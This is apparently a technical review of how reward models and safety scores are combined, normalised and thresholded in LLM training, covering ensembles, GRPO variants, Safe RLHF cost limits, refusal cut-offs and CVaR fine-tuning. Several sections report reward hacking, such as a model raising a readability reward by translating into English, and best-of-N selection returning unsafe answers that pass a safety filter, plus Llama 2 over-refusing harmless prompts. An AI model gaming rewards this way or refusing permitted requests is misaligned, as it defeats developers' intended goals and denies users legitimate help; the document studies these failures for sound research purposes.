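Developers also combine reward models that all predict the same judgements into an ensemble, hoping that their errors will cancel out. An ensemble needs no exchange rate between goals, but offsets can now cause problems. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the median or minimum score across an ensemble is meaningless if each model has its own prompt offset.

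Suppose a cautious developer gives each answer the lower of two models' scores:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Minimum | Model 2 plus 3 | New minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Answer B | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3 |

Adding 3 to both of model 2's scores changes none of its predictions, but the ensemble now ranks B above A. The mean does not have this problem, because B's mean is 0.25 points higher than A's both before and after the change.

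Eisenstein and colleagues fix the offset during training by adding a small penalty to the loss for each pair:

η · (r(x, chosen) + r(x, rejected))².

The penalty pulls the two scores towards opposite sides of zero, so zero becomes roughly the midpoint of a training pair for every model. This makes the models comparable on the same prompt. It also discourages differences in level between prompts, which helped find good answers in the pooled selection tests on HelpSteer. Models trained on labels of individual answers, such as whether a summary is factually correct, do not need the penalty.

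For each task and model size, the researchers trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. All 25 had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. Yet two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best, for both summaries and helpful dialogue. Ensembles of five were more reliable than single models, especially if each member had its own pretraining run. Taking the minimum score generally worked less well than taking the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation, even with the penalty.

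Ensembles of reward models did not stop reward hacking, because the models shared some errors. Policies trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats, and those trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short. Combining the scores differently cannot correct an error that all the reward models make.

### Normalising each reward before adding

In GRPO, the simplest way to pursue several goals is to add the rewards for each answer, then normalise the totals by the group's mean and standard deviation. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, show that the reward with the larger spread then dominates. In very large groups, and if the rewards are unrelated, the correlation between one reward and the advantage is

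standard deviation of that reward / standard deviation of the total.

If two uncorrelated reward scores have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their sum has a standard deviation of 5.1. The sum has a correlation of 0.20 with the first score and 0.98 with the second, so a policy trained on it learns almost nothing about the first goal.

They fix this by normalising each reward separately within the group before adding them, which makes the two correlations equal. They tested this on translation from English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. With ordinary GRPO, a small Llama model learned to raise its readability score by writing in English. A judge model preferred the trained model's translations to the untrained model's only 36 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent after training with separate normalisation.

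*GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) uses the same idea, then normalises again across the whole batch of prompts. It addresses a different problem with GRPO. Suppose two answers are scored on two requirements, and the first answer meets neither. GRPO gives the second answer the same advantage whether it meets one requirement or both, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. Under GDPO, meeting both gives twice the advantage of meeting one, before the batch-wide normalisation.

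GDPO mostly did better than GRPO in the experiments. On a test of calling software tools, using GDPO instead of GRPO raised the average accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 30.2 to 32.8 percent, and its share of correctly formatted answers from 76.3 to 80.7 percent. On AIME, a mathematics competition, GDPO raised another small model's score from 23.1 to 29.4 percent, and the model exceeded the length limit less often. For larger models, the differences in accuracy were smaller and sometimes favored GRPO.

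All of GDPO's rewards in these experiments were rule scores from programs that checked the format, the length, the final answer, the tool calls or whether code passed its tests. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) uses GDPO to train an image generator on both a Bradley-Terry score for human preferences between pictures and a checklist of requirements that a picture either meets or fails. Training on either reward alone made the other worse, while training on both with GDPO improved the checklist result by 10.5 percent and the preference score by 3.5 percent.

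Separate normalisation makes the result independent of each reward's unit, so doubling all the harmlessness scores would no longer change anything. But it also removes real differences in size. Take two answers about cleaning a carpet:

| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Raw sum | Sum after separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Answer B | 1.0 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 0 |

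Suppose answer A is much more helpful than answer B, but B is very slightly more harmless. In a group of two, the advantages on each goal are always 1 and −1, so the two differences cancel out. In larger groups too, a reward that hardly varies across the answers to a prompt has as much influence as one that varies widely.

Rule scores raise a different problem. If every answer in a group passes or every answer fails, the reward has no spread and contributes nothing. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, show that a reward's total signal under GDPO, measured by its squared advantages, is proportional to the share of groups in which it varies. For a pass-or-fail reward with success rate p and groups of G answers, this share is on average

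1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

In groups of four answers, the score for a formatting rule that half the answers break varies within 87.5 percent of groups, compared with only 7.8 percent for a safety rule that 2 percent of answers break. The formatting rule therefore supplies about 11 times as much signal. As a result, equal normalisation gives rare failures little total influence, however serious they are.

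Zheng and colleagues multiply the rarer signal by the square root of the ratio between the two shares, up to a limit. In this example the multiplier would be about 3.4. In their tool-calling experiment, the model learned the required format in 14 to 15 training steps, compared with 19 under GDPO and 34 under GRPO. Its final accuracy was similar to GDPO's. The correction makes each goal supply the same amount of signal, so it is appropriate only if the goals should have equal influence.

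### A fixed scale for all prompts

A developer can correct for the spread of each reward without normalising every group. Ichihara and colleagues also estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older translation data, and used them throughout training. This also prevented the reward hacking and worked nearly as well as normalising each group. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than where the normalisation takes place. But the fixed numbers may not suit new material, because the rewards had different spreads in other translation datasets.

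*ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed scale for helpfulness and harmlessness. The scores come from two reward models trained on preferences, whereas the GDPO experiments used rule scores. *ORPG* calibrates both scores with statistics from 512 separate prompts, subtracts the group mean from each, and divides both by the same number. In the carpet example, the gap in harmlessness would stay much smaller than the gap in helpfulness, and A would still win. The calibration sets one exchange rate between the two goals for all prompts, but that rate reflects how the scores vary on those 512 prompts, not how people value the goals.

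ORPG also changes how the goals affect training. It computes a gradient for each goal, meaning the direction and strength of the change that would improve that goal. If the two gradients are compatible, it reduces the difference in their strengths. If they conflict, it removes from each the part that opposes the other. The table gives average scores over three datasets:

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
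|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 5.17 | 6.44 |
| Shared scale, gradients simply added | 5.19 | 6.70 |
| ORPG | 5.59 | 6.90 |

Almost all of the gain in helpfulness came from coordinating the gradients. The second row's gain in harmlessness may come partly from the shared scale, but that version also handled the two goals' policy updates separately. The same two reward models supplied the training rewards and the final scores, so the comparison cannot be used to tell whether the policy had learned to exploit them.

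In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues trained for correct and short mathematical answers, using rule scores for both and giving correctness priority whenever the gradients conflicted. Average accuracy was 66.7 percent, compared with 59.3 percent under GDPO, but the answers were almost twice as long. This is an improvement only if the additional correct answers are worth more than the cost of generating the additional text.

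### Penalising uneven results

Normalised rewards can still compensate for each other when a method adds or averages them. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, call this constraint neglect. Their method normalises each reward as GDPO does, giving M values Z₁ to Z_M for an answer, but combines them with a soft minimum:

A = −(1/k) · log(average of exp(−k · Zⱼ)).

When k is close to zero, the combined score is nearly the mean of the normalised rewards, and when k is very large, it is nearly the lowest of them. When the rewards differ only slightly, it is approximately their mean minus k/2 times their variance. Suppose one answer has normalised rewards of 1 and 1, and another has 2 and 0. Both have a mean of 1, but with k = 2 the first gets a combined score of 1 and the second only 0.34.

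This resembles aiming to do well on every goal, except that each answer is judged against the others in its group. If all the answers are equally unsafe, they all get a normalised safety reward of zero. Wang and colleagues' method, by contrast, would compare each answer with a reference answer and give them all a low safety score.

Montero and colleagues trained models on medical questions, each with 5 to 17 criteria in a rubric. GPT-4o-mini judged whether an answer met each criterion, so these rewards were pass-or-fail rubric scores, not Bradley-Terry scores. The evaluation was HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions with rubrics of their own. The table gives average scores over five training runs for models with 14 billion parameters:

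| Method | Best point in training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one overall score from the judge | 0.242 | 0.143 |
| GRPO, weighted total of the criteria | 0.232 | 0.039 |
| GDPO | 0.207 | 0.042 |
| Lowest normalised reward | 0.243 | 0.157 |
| RVPO | 0.254 | 0.217 |

RVPO's best score of 0.254 was well above GDPO's 0.207, but GDPO was the weakest method on this measure. RVPO led the method that used a single overall score by only 0.012, less than the variation between RVPO's runs. RVPO had a clearer advantage at the end of training, when the other methods had lost much of their earlier improvement. For the model with 7 billion parameters, however, the single-score method ended slightly ahead of RVPO, at 0.160 against 0.152.

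A soft minimum also gives more influence to unreliable rewards. When the researchers reversed one criterion's verdict half the time, its weight rose to 1.19 times an equal share under RVPO, and to 2.10 times when only the lowest reward counted. They detected no effect on HealthBench scores in this test, which used a smaller model. But neither rule distinguishes low rewards caused by bad answers from those caused by the judge's errors.

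### Setting priorities after normalisation

Normalising each reward separately can erase the priorities a developer has set. The medical rubrics gave each criterion a weight, such as 1.0 for an essential criterion and 0.3 for an optional one. In the main RVPO experiments, the researchers multiplied the rewards by these weights before normalising them. Dividing by the standard deviation then gave an optional criterion's scores of 0 and 0.3 the same values as an essential criterion's scores of 0 and 1. Essential and optional criteria therefore counted equally in the soft minimum.

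Applying the weights after normalisation preserves them. In single runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised GDPO's final HealthBench score from 0.026 to 0.213 but lowered RVPO's from 0.204 to 0.078. Results varied a lot between runs, so these figures are weak evidence about which approach is better. RVPO also gives extra weight to the criteria an answer meets least well, which may not be the essential ones.

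Even weights applied after normalisation may not have the intended effect. Liu and colleagues trained a model to answer mathematics problems correctly and briefly. Lowering the weight on brevity from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. Brevity was so much easier to learn than correctness that the model satisfied the length limit anyway. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly changed its behaviour.

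Giving the reward for brevity only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. Changing the weight on brevity then had a more predictable effect. *What Broke &amp; Why* recommends a similar rule after four unsuccessful attempts to normalise several rewards separately. It attributes the poor results mainly to a diluted correctness signal, but some of the runs also had technical failures, so they do not isolate the effect of normalisation.

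Rewarding brevity only in correct answers gives correctness priority over brevity, but this method requires a clear line between success and failure on the higher-priority goal. An answer checker provides that line in mathematics, whereas a Bradley-Terry score for harmlessness doesn't, because its zero point is arbitrary for each prompt.

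## Can a fixed score decide when a model should refuse?

A system that refuses whenever an answer's harmlessness score falls below a cut-off needs the line between acceptable and unacceptable answers to lie at the same score for every prompt. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt cannot put it there. Suppose annotators compare two answers to each of these prompts:

| Prompt | Answer | Harmlessness score |
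|---|---|---|
| How to break into a neighbour's house | Detailed instructions | 1.0 |
| How to break into a neighbour's house | Vague instructions | 3.0 |
| How to bake a chocolate cake | Recipe with a lot of sugar | 0.5 |
| How to bake a chocolate cake | Recipe with less sugar | 1.5 |

A cut-off of 2 would allow the vague burglary instructions and block both recipes, even though the scores rank the answers in each pair correctly. Subtracting 5 from both burglary scores would let a cut-off of 0 separate the harmful answers from the harmless ones, but the comparisons fit the original and shifted scores equally well.

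Many comparisons are between two safe answers or two unsafe ones. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that in the safety data Meta collected for its chat models, both answers were unsafe in 35 percent of pairs and both were safe in 47 percent. One answer was safe and the other unsafe in the remaining 18 percent, but a record of which answer won does not distinguish these pairs from the rest. Meta could tell them apart only because its annotators also labelled the answers as safe or unsafe.

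### Llama 2's switch between two scores

Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and used a rule to choose between their scores during reinforcement learning. Both raw scores were first converted to a scale from 0 to 1 with the function σ. The reward was the safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to produce unsafe answers, or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, the reward was the helpfulness score.

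Suppose an answer to an untagged prompt has a helpfulness score of 0.8. Before a final rescaling, its reward is 0.8 if its safety score is 0.16, but 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14. Above the cut-off, a higher safety score doesn't increase the reward. The rule therefore doesn't need to specify how many points of helpfulness a point of safety is worth, but it depends heavily on where the cut-off is.

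On Meta's labelled safety test set, 89 percent of the answers scoring below the 0.15 cut-off were unsafe, but the cut-off caught only 55 percent of all unsafe answers. The 89 percent figure depends on how common unsafe answers are. If the test set had the same mix of pairs as the full safety data, about 44 percent of its answers were unsafe, and the cut-off also flagged about 5 percent of the safe ones. At the same error rates, if only 1 percent of the answers to untagged prompts were unsafe, about 90 percent of the flagged answers would be false alarms.

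One of Meta's experiments shows that a model's ranking accuracy is a poor guide to how well a fixed cut-off will work. Meta trained the safety model with and without an extra loss term that taught it to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. The term raised ranking accuracy only from 63.7 to 64.5 percent, but it raised the share of unsafe answers caught at a fixed cut-off of 0.5 (a raw score of zero) from 73.0 to 90.4 percent.

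We would expect this if the labels moved the zero point to a more useful place, but the result covers only the unsafe answers. Lowering every score would also catch more of them, though it would flag more safe answers too. The model without the extra term might have done as well with a different cut-off.

### How labels supply a zero

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, built the zero point into the training of a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers. Annotators first labelled each answer as harmless or harmful, using 14 categories such as violence, privacy violations and financial crime. They then compared pairs of answers for harmfulness and, separately, for helpfulness. If A is the more harmful of two answers to prompt x and B is the other, the loss for the cost model C is

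L = −log σ(C(x, A) − C(x, B)) − log σ(s_A · C(x, A)) − log σ(s_B · C(x, B)),

where s is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, and a prompt offset has no effect on it. The other two terms are small only if harmful answers have positive costs and harmless answers have negative ones.

Suppose A is labelled harmful and has a cost of 1, while B is labelled harmless and has a cost of −1. The loss is 0.13 for the comparison and 0.31 for each label, or 0.75 in total. Adding 3 to both costs leaves the comparison loss at 0.13, but the total rises to 2.27 because B now has a cost of 2 despite its harmless label. The label losses therefore penalise an arbitrary offset in the costs.

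Dai and colleagues interpret each label as a comparison with an imaginary answer whose cost is 0, exactly on the border between safe and unsafe. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer with cost C then gets a harmful label with probability σ(C).

A score's distance from zero is therefore still measured in log-odds, which reflect how much annotators agree that a response is harmful, not how severe the harm is. A crude insult and a recipe for poison could both have a score of 5 if 99.3 percent of annotators would label each one harmful.

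In the three rounds of training, the sign of the cost matched the annotators' label for 95.6, 84.5 and 85.9 percent of test answers. The cost model ordered only 74 to 76 percent of pairs correctly, so it was better at predicting the label than at ranking answers. Still, in the later rounds the sign disagreed with the label for about one answer in seven.

After three rounds, human labelers judged 2.5 percent of answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, down from 53.1 percent. New training data and deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers contributed to this drop, so it does not show how much the zero point alone helped. In a separate test, Dai and colleagues replaced the cost model with the log-odds of an ordinary safety classifier, and harmlessness improved much less, so the comparisons evidently added information that the safety labels lacked.

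### Why an average limit needs sizes

If the cost scale had a meaningful zero, a developer could require every answer to have a cost of at most 0. Only the sign of the cost would matter, so the developer wouldn't need to know how much worse one harmful answer is than another. Dai and colleagues started from this requirement but found it hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost over all prompts and answers instead.

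Training then maximises

helpfulness − λ · cost,

where λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. In GPT-4's judgement, this gave a better balance of helpfulness and harmlessness than any of seven fixed values of λ between 0.01 and 100. But the limit applies to a sum of costs, and a sum depends on their sizes.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, illustrate the problem with two answers whose costs are −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of 0 even though the second answer is unsafe. They call this safety compensation. If the safe answer had a cost of −4, the average would be 0.5 and the model would fail, although the order of the answers and their signs would be the same.

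Labels can barely distinguish these two cases. A cost of −4 means 98.2 percent of annotators would call the answer harmless, and a cost of −10 means 99.995 percent would, so a single label will almost certainly be "harmless" either way. As with a unanimous comparison, the size of the score then depends mostly on the details of training. Dai and colleagues penalised large scores in the second and third rounds but not in the first. They also lowered the limit on average cost from 0 to −3 after the first round. This leaves more room for error, but very safe answers can still offset unsafe ones.

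Compensation also occurred in practice. Peng and colleagues started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit while nearly half its answers had positive costs. Further training with the average limit did not make it safer. They then replaced the cost in the penalty with

max(C(x, y), 0),

so that a safe answer counts as 0 however safe it is and cannot offset an unsafe one. With this change, the number of unsafe answers fell during training. The cost model itself determined which answers counted as unsafe, so this experiment cannot reveal harms that the model misses.

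The average of max(C, 0) is zero only if no answer has a positive cost, so the sizes of the costs don't affect whether a policy meets that standard. But the sizes do matter when some violations remain. With a finite λ, training penalizes one answer with a cost of 6 as much as six answers with a cost of 1, even though the higher cost reflects only greater agreement among annotators.

### A confident limit on an arbitrary scale

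An average measured on a few hundred answers may satisfy the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF. They train a model under a deliberately pessimistic cost limit, then test it on prompts they have held back. For a limit of 0, the model passes only if

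mean cost + t · s/√m ≤ 0,

where m is the number of test answers, s is the standard deviation of their costs, and t depends on the required confidence. If the model fails, the procedure returns "No Solution Found" and the developer can keep the old model.

Suppose the mean cost is −0.2 and the standard deviation is 3. At 95 percent confidence, the upper bound is 0.05 with 400 answers, so the model fails, and −0.08 with 1,600 answers, so it passes. If the test's statistical assumptions hold, the procedure has at most a 5 percent chance of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit.

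This guarantee applies to the learned cost, which HC-RLHF makes harder to interpret. Chittepu and colleagues drop the label terms of *Safe RLHF*, which they believe artificially inflate and deflate costs, and train the cost model on comparisons alone. Subtracting 1 from every cost would then not change the loss, but it would let the model in the example pass with 400 answers, with an upper bound of −0.95. Chittepu and colleagues report that their method produced safe models with high probability for three language models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, but in their theory a model is safe if its average learned cost is within the limit.

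A method that leaves the language model unchanged has the same problem. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use the formula helpfulness − λ · cost to choose among several answers. Their method, LARA, finds λ from 2,000 prompts with 20 answers each. Raising λ lowers the average cost of the ideal policy, so a simple search can find the λ at which that average just meets a chosen limit. The developer doesn't have to guess an exchange rate between helpfulness and harm, but still has to set the limit in the cost model's units.

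That model learned only from comparisons, and 0 was not a useful limit. The researchers used −4 for a Llama model and 0.8 for a Qwen model, because the two had very different average costs before any selection. For Llama, they also tried a range of limits with best-of-20:

| Limit on average cost | λ | Average cost of chosen answers |
|---|---|---|
| −3.0 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.5 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.0 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
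| −4.5 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.0 | No value works | |

The method met every achievable limit. But a limit of −3 had no effect, a limit of −5 could not be met, and lowering the limit from −4 to −4.5 multiplied the weight of cost relative to helpfulness by almost 29. To choose a limit in this narrow range, a developer would have to find out how many answers are harmful at each setting.

λ mattered much more in one evaluation of LARA than in the other. In the first, which used separate reward and cost models, best-of-n without a cost penalty produced very harmful answers. The calibrated λ gave the best balance of reward and cost among methods that left the language model unchanged, though Safe RLHF, which does change the model, did better. In the second, GPT-4o-mini rated the same kind of answers from 1 to 10, and best-of-n scored about the same with λ at 0, 0.6 or 2.

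Chittepu and colleagues think the problem was the judge, because its ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the two models. That is plausible, but the same judge rated answers as more harmless when λ was increased in a different method, which steers the choice of each token. The constraint may therefore have changed the learned costs more than the harm in the answers. Some of the same researchers have also proposed limiting the whole distribution of costs instead of the average.

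### Cut-offs on probabilities

A safety classifier avoids some of these problems because it estimates the probability that an answer is unsafe. Developers can check these estimates by collecting answers with a probability near 10 percent and counting how many are labeled unsafe. If about one in ten are, and the other probabilities are equally accurate, the classifier is calibrated. The label terms in *Safe RLHF* allow the same check on σ(C). Labels on individual answers can't be used to check a score trained only on comparisons, because the score doesn't estimate the probability that an individual answer is unsafe.

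A calibrated probability also makes it possible to derive a cut-off from the harm that each kind of mistake does. Let p be the probability that an answer is unsafe, H the harm of giving an unsafe answer, and R the harm of refusing to give a safe one. Refusing is better when

p · H > (1 − p) · R, or p > R / (H + R).

Suppose a classifier estimates the probability p that an answer is unsafe. Let H be the harm of giving an unsafe answer and R the harm of withholding a safe one. If H is nine times R, the system should refuse when p is above 10 percent. If H is 999 times R, the cut-off should be 0.1 percent. A single cut-off is therefore right for all prompts only if H/R is the same for all of them, which is unlikely when the prompts include both rude jokes and drug doses. The classifier doesn't estimate H or R, so they have to come from another source. Its calibration can also fail on new kinds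 of requests, just as cut-offs on reward scores kept a different share of answers when researchers moved them from HelpSteer to HelpSteer2.

Averaging probabilities instead of costs would also have shown that a low cost was offsetting a high one in Peng and colleagues' example. Costs of −10 and 5 correspond to probabilities of 0.005 percent and 99.3 percent, so the average probability of a harmful label is about 50 percent, and a developer who had set a limit of 5 percent would reject the model.

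*Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2026) compares a fixed cut-off with a rule that uses more of the information in a classifier's scores. For each prompt, the system has several possible answers and a standard refusal. It subtracts the refusal's risk score from each answer's, so the refusal has a score of zero. It then assigns each answer a probability to maximize expected helpfulness while keeping the expected extra risk within a budget. If no answer improves on the refusal within that budget, the system refuses.

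The test used 440 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, each with 16 existing answers that humans had labelled. Both rules used risk scores from Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta. The best fixed cut-off led to a safe answer for 338 requests, and the risk budget did so for 419. According to Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, the classifier gave the additional safe answers a 10 to 50 percent chance of being unsafe.

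Both rules used the same scores, so the difference must come from how they used them. But a system that refused every request in this test would have been safe 440 times, so the count does not measure whether a rule avoids needless refusals. The budget also limits only an average, but that average covers the possible answers to a single prompt, so a very safe answer to one request cannot make up for a dangerous answer to another.

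Nguyen and Tran-Thanh say the main weakness of their method is the calibration of its scores. They prove that if every risk score is wrong by at most ε, reducing the budget by 2ε keeps the true risk within the original limit. The factor is 2 because both the answer's score and the refusal's score can be wrong. When a small Llama model with 1 billion parameters judged the risk of the answers itself, the method chose answers that complied with the unsafe request 41.5 percent of the time, compared with 22.0 percent for the best alternative.

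### Choosing among the answers that pass

Even an accurate cut-off can become less reliable when a system selects from the answers that pass it. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies systems that generate N answers, discard those that a safety model rejects and return the remaining answer with the highest reward. Safety hacking occurs when the returned answer passes the safety model but is unsafe.

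Suppose 1 percent of a model's answers are unsafe but pass the filter, and the reward model gives them higher scores than any safe answer. The system returns one of them whenever at least one appears among the N answers, which has a probability of

1 − 0.99^N.

This probability is 1 percent for a single answer, 63 percent for 100 answers and 99 percent for 500. Wachi and colleagues prove that this can happen even when both models have tiny average errors, because best-of-n selects for the rare cases in which both are wrong.

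Their experiment used 714 harmful requests and 256 answers to each from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. An answer passed if Llama Guard 3 rated it at least 95 percent likely to be safe, and a second classifier, from HarmBench, determined whether the returned answer was unsafe. With the reward model from the *Safe RLHF* project, the share of unsafe answers rose from 9.1 percent at N = 1 to 13.4 percent at N = 256. Choosing at random among the answers that passed did not cause this increase.

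At N = 256, the system had only unsafe answers to choose from in 1.6 percent of cases. In another 11.7 percent, a safe answer was available but an unsafe one had a higher reward. With a Skywork reward model and everything else unchanged, the second figure dropped to 5.3 percent and the total to 6.8 percent, which is below the unsafe rate for a single answer. The unsafe rate therefore depended on which answers the reward model preferred, and a larger N did not always increase it.

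This is proxy error, and a better scale alone would not remove it. Applying an increasing function to either model's scores would not change which answer the system returns, provided the developer adjusts the cut-off to match. Calibration doesn't help either, because calibrated scores are accurate only on average. Among answers scored as 4 percent likely to be unsafe, 4 in 100 are unsafe, and a reward model that gives high scores to detailed compliance with harmful requests will tend to pick those 4.

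Wachi and colleagues also tried a method that keeps the choice from concentrating too much on the highest rewards. With the first reward model, it kept the share of unsafe answers closer to that of random choice. With Skywork, it produced more unsafe answers than ordinary best-of-n (8.7 percent against 6.8 percent) because the high-reward answers were more often safe.

### How much over-refusal comes from the scale?

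There is very little direct evidence that Bradley-Terry scaling causes models to refuse the wrong requests. The experiment with the extra loss term in *Llama 2* comes closest, but it tested the reward model on unsafe answers and did not count refusals by the trained chat model. *Llama 2* also reports that as Meta added more safety data, the chat model became more hesitant about harmless prompts with sensitive words, such as a request about a dessert called "sex in a pan". But Meta varied the amount of data, not the zero point or the spacing of the scores, and a model can learn to avoid certain words however the scores are scaled.

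The other experiments mostly measured harmful answers, average costs or general helpfulness, but Nguyen and Tran-Thanh tested ordinary requests, where all the possible answers had similarly low risk. They found that their risk budget, a fixed cut-off and best-of-n gave much the same results. However, they used risk scores for individual answers, not scores from pairwise training.

A direct test would start with a reward model whose zero point was set using labels. For some prompts, it would add a known offset to all the answers' scores, then train one policy on the original scores and another on the altered ones. Both sets of scores would rank the answers to each prompt identically. If a rule with a fixed cut-off then produced more refusals of harmless requests on the altered prompts, the offsets would have to be the cause.

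## Are the scores fit for decisions about risk?

A policy that usually gives better answers may also occasionally give a terrible one. Suppose policy A always gives an answer with a reward of 0, while 99 percent of policy B's answers have a reward of 1 and the other 1 percent are bad. B has the higher average reward if the reward for a bad answer is above −99, and the lower average if it is below. Knowing only that the bad answer is worse than A's is therefore not enough to choose between the policies.

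Averages can also hide bad answers. For example, very safe answers can offset unsafe ones under a limit on the average harm score. Several research groups have therefore trained models on their worst outcomes instead. These methods also depend on the size of the scores, and they use the part of the scale where comparisons give the least information.

### Averaging the worst cases

The usual measure of the worst outcomes is CVaR, the average over the worst share α of cases. For a reward R, it is

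CVaR_α(R) = (1/α) · ∫₀^α q_u(R) du.

The quantile q_u(R) is the smallest value x for which R ≤ x with probability at least u. When α is 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and lowering α focuses it on rarer failures. If R has a continuous distribution, the formula simplifies to E[R | R ≤ q_α(R)], the average of the rewards at or below the quantile.

Suppose two policies are compared on a single prompt by the average score of their worst 20 percent of cases. P always gives an answer that scores −1, so its average is −1. Q gives an answer that scores −5 in 10 percent of cases and one that scores 1 otherwise. The worst 20 percent of Q's cases are half −5 and half 1, so their average is −2 and P ranks higher. If the bad answer scored −2 instead of −5, it would still be the worst of the three answers, but the average of Q's worst 20 percent would be −0.5 and Q would rank higher.

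| Measure | P | Q, bad answer at −5 | Q, bad answer at −2 | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, worst 20% | −1 | −2 | −0.5 | P, then Q |
| Mean | −1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | Q both times |
| 5% quantile | −1 | −5 | −2 | P both times |
| 20% quantile | −1 | 1 | 1 | Q both times |

Q has the higher mean in both cases, but P would have the higher mean if the bad answer scored −25. A scale built from the developer's own choices between lotteries would determine these scores and already reflect the developer's attitude to risk, so comparing the means would be enough. Bradley-Terry scores are not built from such choices.

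### Criteria that need only the order

Comparisons by any quantile, including the median, stay the same after any increasing change to the scores. But a quantile doesn't reflect how extreme the scores beyond it are. Q does better on the 20 percent quantile however terrible its bad answer is, because that answer is too rare to affect the quantile.

First-order stochastic dominance compares whole distributions of scores. One policy dominates another if, for every cut-off, it is at least as likely to score above it. Equivalently, each of its quantiles is at least as high. Dominance also holds after any increasing transformation of the scores, and a policy that dominates another has at least as high a mean and CVaR on every such scale. The drawback is that often neither policy dominates. When Q's bad answer is at −5, for example, Q is more likely than P to score above 0, but P is more likely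 to score above −3. The same happens whenever one policy accepts a small risk of a worse answer in return for better typical answers.

These guarantees assume one prompt, or scores with the same zero for all prompts. Suppose a new policy has costs of 1 and 4 on two equally common prompts, and the old policy has a cost of 3 on both. Neither policy dominates when a developer pools the costs across prompts. Subtracting 2 from all costs on the second prompt gives the new policy costs of 1 and 2 and the old one costs of 3 and 1. The new policy now dominates, although the subtraction does not affect comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

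### Training on the worst answers

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) changes which answers PPO learns from. In each round, the policy writes a batch of answers and a reward model scores them. Early in training, the policy learns from the whole batch, so that it sees enough successes. The method then gradually drops the highest-scoring answers until only the lowest 20 or 40 percent remain.

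They trained GPT-2, an old model with 117 million parameters, to continue film reviews positively and to continue Wikipedia comments and other web text without toxicity. The rewards came from ready-made sentiment and toxicity classifiers, not from models trained on comparisons. On the most negative film prompts, the average sentiment score was −0.44, compared with −1.16 after ordinary RLHF. The average score on the most toxic prompts also improved, from 1.69 to 2.06 for the comments and from 2.56 to 2.83 for the web text.

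The same classifiers supplied the rewards and measured these gains, so a policy that had learned to exploit their errors would score equally well. The figures are also averages over the hardest prompts, not over the worst answers. For the web text, the average over all prompts also rose, from 4.29 to 4.58. At least there, the policy did not sacrifice average reward for safety, so the benefit may come partly from training on hard prompts.

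Picking the lowest scores from a batch that covers many prompts would be risky with a pairwise reward model, because a prompt with a low offset would produce low scores whatever the quality of its answers. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by computing CVaR separately for each prompt and then averaging over prompts. An offset changes a prompt's CVaR by the same amount for every policy, so it cancels when policies are compared. The sizes of the gaps between scores still matter, and a good result on one prompt can still make up for a bad result on another.

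Their method trains a single policy that takes α as an input, so that a developer can choose the level of caution after training. It uses another formula for CVaR:

CVaR_α(R) = max over η of {η − (1/α) · E[max(η − R, 0)]}.

When Q's bad answer scores −5, the best η is 1, which gives 1 − 5 · 0.1 · 6 = −2, as before. During training, a small network predicts η for each prompt and each α, and the policy learns to increase the whole expression.

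The main tests used a model with 70 million parameters. The table compares it with two policies that Liu and colleagues trained with the earlier method, each for one fixed α. Harmlessness is the negative of a learned cost, and sentiment is the estimated probability that a review is positive.

| Policy | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Sentiment, worst 20% | Sentiment, worst 80% |
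|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Trained for the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| One policy with adjustable α | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The adjustable policy did about as well as policies trained for each α separately. On harmlessness, the policy trained for the worst 10 percent was better even across the worst 80 percent, so caution did not visibly lower harmlessness scores. The sentiment results show the expected trade-off, but they varied by about 0.25 between training runs.

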